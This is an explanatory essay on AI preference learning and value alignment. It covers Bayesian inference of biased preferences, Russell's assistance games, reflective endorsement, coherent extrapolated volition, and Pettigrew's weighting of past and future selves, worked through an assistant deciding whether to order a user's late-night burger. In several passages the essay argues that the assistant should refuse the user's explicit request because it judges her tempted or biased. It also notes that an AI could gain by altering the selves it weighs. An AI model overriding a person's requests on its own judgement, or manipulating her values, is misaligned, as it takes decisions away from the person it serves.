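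This calculation takes for granted that she is naive, that k = 1 and that donuts have certain utilities. Evans and colleagues don't assume any of this. Their program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, discount strength, noise and type of walker (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It works out how probable the observed walk would be under each combination θ, and applies Bayes' rule:

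P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) × P(θ)

Before any observation, the program spreads probability evenly over a limited range of values for each quantity. Its answer is a probability distribution, which can include several explanations. For example, if the noodle shop is closed, someone who took the longer route might have been avoiding donuts, or might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

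In three episodes, the walker eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, by the longer route. From these, the program infers a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the cafe. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason to make the detour, so a model without time inconsistency can explain the detour only as noise. That model infers that she prefers donuts, and its predictions of her future choices are vague.

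A probability of 0.59 is odds of only about 1.4 to 1, and it depends on the program's starting assumptions. It rises if the program initially treats very noisy walkers as less likely.

### What human judges made of the walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed, and had seen two earlier episodes that suggested she preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations, and gave the highest scores to the explanation that she gave in to temptation on the first walk and avoided it on the detour.

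In the second experiment, 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. This time, false beliefs and simple preferences were more popular than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker didn't know there was a closer donut store. The program's top three explanations were the same as the participants'.

The third experiment showed 50 people the three episodes, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the true split may be even. An even split would still count against the idea that people simply infer a preference from the more frequent choice.

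The experiments compare a program's inferences about what an invented walker prefers with people's guesses, and there are no real preferences to check either against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

### Russell's uncertain machine

If a program is only 59% sure what someone prefers, it still has to do something. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, builds his whole approach on this uncertainty. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates it as three principles:

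1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers model a machine helping a person as an assistance game. In the simplest version, the machine's job is to make the outcome as good as possible for the person, but only she knows how good each outcome is for her. The machine therefore has to learn from her behaviour, which includes commands, requests and even inaction.

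The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant is about to book a holiday. It puts a 70% chance on the holiday being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance on its being worth −10. Booking straight away has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the assistant asks the user first, and she says no when the holiday would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The assistant has the same reason to accept correction and to let her switch it off. If it were already certain what she wanted, it would gain nothing by asking.

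But asking is only useful if she tends to answer correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected value of asking is 7 − 10e, which falls below 4 when e is above 0.3. Someone with a strong craving might well be wrong that often, at least as judged by her planning self. Russell's machine therefore also needs a model of human error, and Russell himself says it must take into account how people actually think.

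Russell doesn't assume that people know their own preferences. He had deliberately never tried durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, and he couldn't work out just by thinking which group he belonged to. People can also be wrong about what they like. Someone may avoid durian until a friend slips some into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. A machine that knew her genes might have predicted this before she tasted it.

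He is more cautious about other apparent errors. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people hold a hand in painfully cold water, once for 60 seconds at 14°C, and once for the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more at 15°C. Most preferred to repeat the longer version, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explained this by distinguishing an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which makes the decisions and judges an experience mainly by its peak and its end. Kahneman called the choice a mistake, but also wrote that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want.

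Russell replies that people need not rank experiences by adding up their moments. A person might prefer a life with pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to one with 10 in every period, even though the total is lower (40 against 50). If so, a machine that "corrected" this preference would replace it with its designer's theory of a good life.

Russell also separates learning about preferences from changing them. The durian eater learned something that was already true of her, so a machine can sensibly try to find it out in advance. When illness or a new culture changes what someone wants, there may be no mistake to correct. Russell asks whether a machine should then satisfy the person's 2022 preferences, their 2035 preferences or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

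### When irrational behaviour is easier to read

The donut example suggests that a biased choice can reveal more about someone's preferences than a rational one. Someone who didn't discount would walk to the cafe whenever x was above 2, so her arrival there would show only that x exceeded 2. An observer who knows how the naive walker discounts can infer from her lapse that x is between 6.4 and 20.

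Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can make a person's preferences easier to infer. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small artificial worlds. For seven of the eight, a program that knew the bias and had enough data inferred the person's rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person, at some strength of the bias.

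They repeated the test with a simulated driver joining a lane of traffic. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. With a plan of seven steps, she merged between two cars whatever her rewards were, so her driving revealed almost nothing. With three steps, a driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. From the errors that Chan and colleagues report, one can work out that the program typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.50 for the short-sighted driver and 0.25 for the far-sighted one. With four candidates, 0.25 is no better than guessing. (These figures are geometric means.)

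The advantage can disappear if the program misunderstands people's errors. When Chan and colleagues had it treat biased people as making only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a machine that doesn't allow for discounting would take the naive walker's lunch as a sign that she likes donuts better. But a rough model of the bias often did better than assuming random errors, whether the program knew the type of bias but not its strength or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

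These people were all simulated, because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function to check whether a program has inferred it correctly. Chan and colleagues also had to tell the program which bias the simulated people had. They cite an earlier attempt by Shah and colleagues to have a neural network learn people's biases from data. The attempt brought very little benefit, which Shah's team blamed on the network's brittleness.

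Evans himself doubts that an AI can always infer true preferences from behavior. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Davey (2018), he describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Her choice might reflect a bias, or she might value living for the moment. Evans thinks telling biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general, and some formal impossibility results also suggest this.

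### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if machines had unlimited data. In their view, purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have studied the shell's faults in detail, but they have assumed that the inner agent forms consistent preferences without ever explaining how.

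Their first example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, because both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high, $3.12 is too low, or both figures are wrong.

Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing a different snack for next week, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether a worker should get the healthy or the unhealthy snack.

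Infante and colleagues use an imaginary person called SuperReasoner to test whether perfect reasoning would reveal someone's true preference, as defenders of this view might say. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. Nothing in SuperReasoner's powers seems to guarantee that his choice wouldn't depend on where the cake is. He can calculate the cake's effect on his arteries, but intelligence and information don't determine how much he should enjoy it or how far the sight of it should sway him.

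Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, goes on them anyway and immediately regrets them. Her concern, knowledge and regret are all part of her ordinary psychology, and together they show that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but they still hold that his example makes sense only if one assumes an inner rational agent.

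Hausman seems to have the stronger argument about the binges. One can define a purified preference as what someone would prefer if her attitudes fitted together, without claiming that any part of her mind already holds it. But his example works because nearly everything else about the woman supports the same preference. The mug owners have no regret or wider goal to show which price is right, and either price could belong to a consistent set of preferences. The objection still holds for cases like theirs, though it no longer depends on the picture of an agent in a shell. Sugden would rather give people opportunities to choose than satisfy preferences that someone else has reconstructed for them.

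The model of Evans and colleagues depends on a similar judgement. They treat the walker's undiscounted utilities as her preferences and the extra weight she gives to a donut within reach as a bias. Her walks can show that nearness affects her choices, but Evans and colleagues decided that this effect isn't part of her preferences. Shefrin and Thaler had made the same complaint about Strotz's trust in early decisions.

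### What the assistant does for Alice

An assistant built on this view treats both of Alice's requests as evidence about what she really wants, so it has to estimate how likely each explanation of her second request is.

Suppose the assistant thinks temptation and a change of mind equally likely, and Alice's order arrives late at night after a long day. If nine in ten orders caused by temptation come at such times, but only three in ten of those caused by a change of mind, the probability of temptation rises to

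0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

If refusing wrongly is as bad as ordering wrongly, the assistant should refuse.

The assistant could ask Alice whether she wants it to keep refusing next week, since asking whether she is sure won't help. She should say yes if she discounts hyperbolically and still cares about her health, because next week's burger is too far away to tempt her, and no if she has changed her mind. The snack experiment suggests that hunger may distort this answer too, so it would be better to ask after she has eaten, though that would be too late for tonight's decision.

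Russell discusses a similar wish, in which Harriet, the person in many of his examples, says she wants her preferences to change so that she wants cake less. He argues that she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference. On this reading, Alice's first instruction expresses her preference, and the assistant supplies the missing ability. Russell favours aids that make the long-term consequences of a decision more visible, so an assistant that follows his approach might begin by showing Alice how the order would affect her plan.

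If she still insists, his approach gives the assistant a reason to accept her second request, because it is a correction. But the assistant has less reason to accept a correction from someone it believes is making a mistake, and how often it believes this depends on its model of her errors. If the designers treat a preference for immediate pleasure as a bias, as Evans and colleagues do, the assistant will give tonight's burger no more weight than the same burger next month, and will probably refuse.

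## The view that an AI should serve what a person would want on reflection

If an assistant refuses Alice's request for a burger because its designers classed her liking for immediate pleasure as a bias, the designers have decided for her whether that liking should count. On another view, Alice should decide this herself. On this view, the assistant should follow her reflective endorsement rather than her latest request or a preference that her mistakes hide. Reflective endorsement is the approval she gives, or would give, to a desire after calm, informed thought. If she thinks about her late-night cravings on a quiet morning and wants them to count for less, the assistant should discount them, but not if she would rather be someone who sometimes gives in.

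This view doesn't require a person to have a coherent utility function, and it uses her own standards. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of tying a person's good to her own motivations. If her good had no connection to them, it would be hard to say why she should care about it.

### Wanting to be without a want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire.

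A smoker who throws away her cigarettes wants to smoke but also wants to refrain. If she wants her desire to refrain to determine what she does, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Some second-order desires, meaning desires about one's own desires, are not volitions. Frankfurt describes a physician who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but does not want to take it.

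Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same craving and always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. He identifies with the desire to refrain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, although he may reason carefully about how to get the drug. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan applies the distinction to smoking, arguing that a smoker who is unfree but not a wanton would see her addicted desires as external to herself.

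On this view, two people who behave identically may need different help from an AI. The unwilling addict might welcome an assistant that refuses to order cigarettes, while the wanton has no second-order volition for it to serve. The assistant would have to ask, because even someone who throws her cigarettes away might have no such volition and only want to stop her flat from smelling.

Second-order volitions can also be foolish. Frankfurt accepts that people may form them without serious thought. Someone might want to lose her taste for coffee because of a false rumour about its effects. So the view must also specify what the person should know when she judges her desires.

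### Advice from a better-informed self

This view draws on ideal-adviser theories. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes, and that he can learn this from experience.

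Railton imagines an improved Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances and reasons without error. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie is what the improved Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want.

What the adviser wants for herself can differ from what she wants for her ordinary self. A perfectly informed person has no use for a guidebook, but she would want her ordinary self to take one. An adviser with perfect self-control could safely keep cigarettes in the house, but if she knows that her ordinary self will smoke them, she will advise throwing them away.

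### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea as the goal for a very powerful AI. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

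Other cases need more extrapolation. The AI Yudkowsky proposed would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He meant this for humankind as a whole, but many parts of the idea also apply to one person.

The wish to be a better person plays the same role as Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition. He would also have the AI consider which of Fred's desires Fred wants it to count.

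Three quantities describe how far an extrapolation of what a person would want can be trusted. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI finds only a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her today. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

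Where people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If what people would want is too unpredictable or self-contradictory, it should set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky also says the AI should need less certainty to prevent something than to promote it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this chance may be too low to justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably high enough to justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

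Yudkowsky's proposal is a sketch. He calls the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated", and by the end of the essay he has moved his rules about the AI's influence out of the core design. He leaves this change of mind visible in the text and adds that he might drop the whole idea within a year.

### Building a utility function from small judgements

The researcher Stuart Armstrong starts closer to the preferences a person already has. He wants to construct an adequate utility function from her partial preferences, rather than expecting to discover a finished one in her. Each partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor with everything else the same.

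In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents these judgements by a function J(x, y). It is positive if the person ranks x above y and negative if she ranks y above x, and its size is the strength of the preference, so J(x, y) = −J(y, x). At any given moment, J is undefined for most pairs, because she isn't thinking about them.

The AI fills some of the gaps by considering hypotheticals. These are short interventions, such as a question from a friend or an email, that would make her think about a pair and judge it. Armstrong counts only her reaction to the first intervention in a short period, perhaps a week, so that the AI has little chance to change her values while measuring them. Nobody could try all these interventions on a real person, so the AI has to estimate most of her reactions.

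The AI then groups similar judgements, extends them to new situations, gives them weights and adds them up. Her preferences about her own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights.

Suppose Alice's liking for burgers counts 5 in favour of ordering one tonight, and her concern for her health counts 4 against. These weights favour ordering the burger. Suppose she also wants her cravings to matter less. If this meta-preference cuts their weight by 40%, her liking for burgers counts only 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the weights favour not ordering. If the meta-preference is weak and cuts the weight by only 10%, her liking counts 4.5, so the weights still favour ordering. The cut must exceed 20% to change the result.

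Finding these numbers is the difficult part. Armstrong suggests looking for judgements in which the person trades one concern against another, but his method still depends on a common scale for cravings, health and wishes about oneself. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

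Some of his questions are about things the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. He calls these one-step hypotheticals and describes them as the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. They ask what she would think on meeting a new problem, without supposing that she were smarter.

Suppose Alice has never thought about how her diet should work at parties. An AI could ask her a one-step question, such as "If a friend brings pizza to your birthday, should I remind you of your plan?" She can answer in a few seconds with the attitudes she already has. With a long idealisation, the AI would instead predict what Alice would think if she had studied nutrition and ethics for ten years and knew what it was like to be both an athlete and a gourmet. The idealised Alice might have excellent reasons for banning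 pizza, or for giving up the diet, but today's Alice might not understand them.

Armstrong's method would remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but because it stays close to the person, it would keep her other faults. If she is selfish or bigoted, her utility function will reflect that.

### Why should the higher desire win?

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks what gives a second-order desire its authority. It is still only a desire, so bringing it into a conflict between desires only adds another competing desire. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins, and someone might likewise not care which of her second-order desires wins. A third-order desire would raise the same question.

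Frankfurt foresaw the regress and argued that a person can commit herself so decisively to one desire that no further question about higher-order desires remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider desires of a higher order. He adds that if the commitment itself matters, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, and higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

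Watson instead distinguishes between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no merit at all in doing so. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would state, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life.

This seems to make a modified form of the view defensible. Alice's wish to be free of her cravings has authority if it expresses what she thinks worthwhile, not because it is a wish about a wish. This also suggests a problem for Armstrong's sum. If her cravings get a positive weight just because they are strong, a strong enough craving can outweigh everything she values.

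But Watson's distinction doesn't always favour restraint. Someone who sees nothing wrong with moving away from her family may still feel guilty about it, only because of her upbringing, and then the guilt is the alien desire. Appetites can also be part of what a person values. Most people would think they had lost something if they never felt hungry again and tasteless capsules replaced their meals. Alice may value eating burgers with friends, and some people come to regret too much self-control.

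Watson also notes that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement. While she is hungry, Alice may sincerely say that tonight's burger is worthwhile, but disagree before and afterwards. An assistant therefore can't identify her values just by asking what she thinks is good. It also has to choose a time when desire isn't affecting her judgement, and such a time is easier to recognise with food than with ambition or love.

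### Lives that must be lived to be known

Lonnie's adviser needs only a few facts about milk and water, but an adviser choosing between lives as a surgeon and a shepherd would also have to know what it is like to live each life. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) examines the ideal of a standpoint from which a person could survey all her possible lives. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable.

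One difficulty is how the adviser could collect the experiences. Suppose she lives as a surgeon first and then as a shepherd. She can't learn what herding is like for someone who has never known anything else, because she remembers being a surgeon. To avoid this, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she would still need some set of tastes to compare the lives, and the tastes that made her enjoy one might make her dislike the other. For example, if she kept the surgeon's love of pressure, she might find herding dull.

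She can't simply drop both sets of tastes. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser with none of the person's limits may have lost what made some things matter to her.

Learning can also replace a person's interests. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. She wonders whether a large random board could end up completely empty. If the hunter-gatherer received her education, he might come to care about her question, but it doesn't follow that he wanted the answer all along. Yudkowsky himself asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the better-educated Freds he might become.

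This objection is strongest for choices that change a person deeply. It is weaker against Alice's assistant, because Alice has eaten burgers and knows what it is like to regret them.

### When reflection can end in different places

Even without any new experiences, the order in which someone hears arguments can affect her conclusion. Suppose she can't decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her family. Each argument moves her one point towards its side, but only half a point if she already leans the other way. If she hears the argument for staying first, she moves one point towards staying and then half a point back, so she ends up leaning towards staying. If she hears the argument for leaving first, she ends up leaning towards leaving by the same amount. She hears the same two arguments in both cases, so there is no single thing she would want on reflection.

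In the gambling experiments described earlier, everyone who saw the combined odds chose the better pair of bets, but some students kept their preference reversals even under pressure. It is probably easier for people to agree about bets than about how to live.

Supporters of the view can reply that an AI doesn't need a complete answer. It could estimate the person's judgement under many orders and wordings, act where the results agree, and leave the rest to her. If some well-informed versions of her would choose surgery and others the hills, perhaps neither life is better for her. Short steps also help because they give her fewer chances to drift. Armstrong expects the answers to his hypotheticals to contradict each other sometimes, and more often than answers to everyday questions. But he doesn't expect them to be random, so the AI can learn something about her from the pattern of contradictions.

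The reply works well for choices that can wait, but it has drawbacks. If the AI wrongly models a person as caring most about her health, all the simulated versions of her may agree because of that error. Short steps keep her close to her present self, so they also preserve her prejudices and her sensitivity to how questions are worded. Leaving a matter open isn't always neutral either, since the guests will eat the nuts if the AI can't decide whether to remove them from the table.

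### A question for a calm morning

The assistant should settle as much as possible with Alice before she is hungry. After breakfast, it could ask, "If you want fast food late at night, should I refuse, remind you of your plan, or order it?" It could ask again on another day, once mentioning her health and once mentioning her freedom to choose. Her view after a few such evenings would also be useful, since she would know the consequences by then.

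If she consistently asks the assistant to refuse, it should refuse tonight's order and tell her that she can change the rule in the morning. This lets her revise her plans without abandoning them at each craving. If she says she has new advice from her doctor, the assistant should take that into account straight away, because she gave her earlier answers without it.

The case is harder when Alice has never endorsed a refusal and the assistant only predicts that she would. Yudkowsky warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. In his view, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He doesn't extend this rule to a powerful genie, which he thinks should not grant a deadly wish merely because it has given a warning. But the stakes are much lower when Alice wants a burger, and her assistant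 can misjudge her as easily as a friend can. If she has heard its reasons and still wants the food, her disagreement should count for more than its prediction of what she would say if she were calmer.

If her morning answers conflict, the assistant has no consistent reflective preference to enforce. It could show her the plan she made, offer to wait twenty minutes, and place the order if she still wants it.

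## The view that present and future selves each have a claim

Alice's answers may keep conflicting however calmly she thinks, and then her assistant may have no mistake to correct. On another view, the Alice who plans the diet and the Alice who wants a burger are like two flatmates who disagree about the heating. Neither flatmate is wrong about what she wants, and both have to live with the temperature, so both have a claim and they need an arrangement that is fair to each.

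Thomas Schelling's smoker, divided into two selves, fits this view, but it is most convincing when the change is deep and lasting. Someone who values her evenings with friends may adopt a child and come to value evenings with the child more. Calling her earlier preference a mistake, or her later one a distortion, just takes one self's side. Calm thought doesn't settle the matter either, because she may calmly prefer a childless life before the adoption and the child after it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), calls such events personally transformative, as Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) explains. Emigration may be another example, since people's values tend to move towards those of the society around them.

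### The count who changed his mind

The philosopher Derek Parfit laid much of the foundation for this view in 1984. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) retells one of his examples, about a young Russian count who will inherit vast estates. The count is a socialist and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it, and years later he does ask.

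Parfit thinks she should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older man is, in a sense that matters ethically, a different person from the one who received the promise. He therefore cannot release her from it, just as a son cannot release his father from a promise the father made to the son's mother.

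According to Parfit, what matters here is psychological connectedness, the overlap between two selves in memories, beliefs, character and values. It comes in degrees. The count is strongly connected to the man he was yesterday but weakly to the socialist he was in his youth.

### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew turns this idea into a rule for making decisions. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities that the selves give to an outcome x, the group's utility is

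U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … , with weights that add up to 1

The present self supplies the probabilities, because her current beliefs should already take account of what she learned earlier. Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from the selves' views than necessary. If one self values an outcome at 4 and another at 8, a compromise of 10 makes little sense, because 8 is closer to both. He shows that the same reasoning rules out everything except weighted averages when there are many outcomes.

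His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work is worth 5 to her now and would still be worth 5 later. Police work is worth only 3 to her now, but police training tends to make people value conformity more, and afterwards the job would be worth 10 to her. If her past selves get no weight and her present self gets w, police work is better when

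3w + 10(1 − w) > 5

which means that w is below 5/7. She can therefore rationally choose a job she doesn't now want, even if she gives her present self somewhat more weight than her future self.

The same method can be tried on the gym-goer who has paid for her membership and would rather go home when she reaches the door. By her planning self's weights, exercising is better than going home by 2. By the weights of the self at the door, it is worse by 1. If the planning self has weight w, exercise wins when

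2w − (1 − w) > 0

so w must be above 1/3. With equal weights, she exercises.

Pettigrew probably wouldn't count the self at the door as a separate member of the group. He thinks that temptation leaves a person's values unchanged but interferes with acting on them, which is why she feels torn. In one of his examples, a lifelong atheist is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. In another, a woman converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's Pietà, and asks for a priest when she is dying after a car accident. He thinks the atheist is only tempted, whereas the woman's values have changed. The gym calculation is therefore for those who, like Schelling, are willing to treat a tempted self as a party with her own wishes.

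### Putting two selves on one scale

Suppose the self at the door minds three times as much as the numbers suggest, so that exercising costs her 3. Exercise now wins only when

2w − 3(1 − w) > 0

and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 3/5. With equal weights, she goes home. Tripling all the utilities of the self at the door changes none of her own choices, so her behaviour can't show which version is right.

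The difficulty comes from how utilities are measured. The standard method gives a person's worst outcome one number and her best outcome a higher one, then places every other outcome between them by finding the gamble between worst and best that she considers equally good. The two end numbers are arbitrary, and changing them doesn't affect how a single self ranks the options, but it can change which option has the highest total across selves.

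Even in the gym example, more than one scale seems natural. The planning self counts the effort at half because it is one step in the future. For both selves to count the same effort equally, the planning self's numbers must double, which raises her gain to 4 and lowers the threshold to 1/5.

One remedy is to give every self 0 for her worst outcome and 1 for her best. But then someone who imagines worse and worse tortures gets more and more utility from a lemon ice cream, because the worst outcome on her scale is now worse. Another remedy is to imagine being each self in turn and ask which position is better. If Paul is right that people can't accurately imagine being someone whom an experience has transformed, this method fails where it is most needed.

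Looking for things whose value hasn't changed is also difficult, because utilities belong to whole outcomes. Aneri may like chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as before, but an outcome that includes chocolate ice cream also includes a job, which she now values differently.

Pettigrew proposes comparing changes in utility instead. Suppose that before her training Aneri assigned a utility of 4 to life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream and 3 to the same life with vanilla. If she later judges that the chocolate version has gained value equal to that difference of 1, its new utility is 5 on the old scale. A second judgement of this kind fixes another point, and two points are enough to put all her new utilities on the old scale.

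The earlier Aneri has to choose, but only the later one can make these comparisons. The method is more promising for conflicts that recur. The gym-goer has planned many visits and stood at the door many times, so she can remember both points of view, although she may remember the craving less vividly than the plan.

### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves the weights almost entirely open, but he suggests reasons for choosing some over others. One is the sacrifices earlier selves made. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier selves' schoolwork earned her university place, so he thinks it is reasonable for her to give their wishes some weight, and that she may even owe it to them.

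He also follows Parfit in giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that this leads people to reverse their plans. Memories of trivial things fade within minutes, while important ones last for years, so connectedness falls steeply at first and then levels off. Discounting that follows connectedness is therefore roughly hyperbolic, and people who discount that way can be exploited. For example, someone might pay for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, then pay again in the afternoon to exchange it for a ticket to *In the Heights* that she could have had for free.

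Pettigrew accepts that the gym-goer can be exploited but denies that this makes her irrational. One steady preference would have served her better for those two offers, but no steady preference would serve both her morning and afternoon selves better in every situation. This is a useful defence of people who change, but it is less convincing for the gym-goer, because forgetting a few trivial things between home and the gym seems a poor reason to care less about her health.

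Why not give every self the same weight? *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases*, reports that she wants people to care as much about their distant future selves as about their present ones. Pettigrew's reply is that equal weights reward a person for adapting to anything. Suppose someone's past and present selves value life in an oppressive society at 2 and life in a reformed one at 4. If she campaigns for reform, all three of her selves will have 4. If she gives up and learns to love the oppression, her future self will value it at 9, and the average is

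(2 + 2 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.3

so equal weights tell her to give up. An AI that could alter the selves it weighs would have the same incentive.

Pettigrew avoids this by giving less weight to selves whose values are far from the present self's. For example, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to charity now, although he expects to want the money back when he retires. If the older Fernando's wish becomes more extreme, his values move further from the present Fernando's and he gets less weight, so he can't win just by wanting the money more.

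Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* reverses the example. Fernanda would like to spend the 10% on quirky portraits, but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give the older Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, but Burri objects that it allows so many different weights that it gives little practical guidance. An assistant applying the theory would also need a source for the weights, which a person can choose for herself.

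### Armstrong's two rewards

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, reduces the conflict to two rewards inside one simulated person. A long-term reward L fades slowly with delay and a short-term reward S fades quickly. At turn t, the person tries to maximise

the sum over all delays τ of (γ_L)^τ · L(t+τ) + (γ_S)^τ · S(t+τ), with γ_S smaller than γ_L

If she used only one of the discount rates, her discounting would be exponential and her plans would never reverse. With both, her plans can reverse because she restarts the calculation at each turn. Suppose γ_L is 1, γ_S is 1/2, and a treat gives her 3 units of S but takes away 2 units of L. When the treat is in front of her, it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and she takes it. One turn earlier, it was worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and she planned to refuse it.

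Armstrong considers three ways for an AI to make her consistent, none of which he finds ideal. One is to freeze the reward function she has today. Under that function, 3 units of S ten turns from now count for only about 0.003, so freezing soon removes nearly all her short-term pleasures. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition, since anyone who designs a successor will want it to share her present goals. That may be true of the self who does the designing, but it gives the later selves no say. The timing also matters, because if she freezes her reward with a treat in front of her, she will take that treat and refuse all later ones.

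The AI could instead use the same discount rate for both rewards. Then the treat is worth taking however far off it is, and she will start planning her life around treats.

Armstrong also suggests that the AI look at how she sees herself. If she regards treats as a sin, the AI can remove them. If she regards them as a quirk, it can design a new reward function that gives her about as many treats as she has now, with less wasted effort. The second option keeps her life recognisable, but it assumes that the present balance between her rewards is right. Someone who gives in every night would keep giving in, with less effort. She may also call treats a sin in the morning and a quirk at night, and then the AI still has to choose which view to follow.

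### When a person is not aligned with herself

The post *The self-unalignment problem* points out that a person may not be aligned even with herself, because her wishes can conflict. In its simple model, a person has several parts with different goals but a shared picture of the world, and some process turns the parts' wishes into actions. "What she wants" could then mean what the parts want, the result of that process, or the result of some better process.

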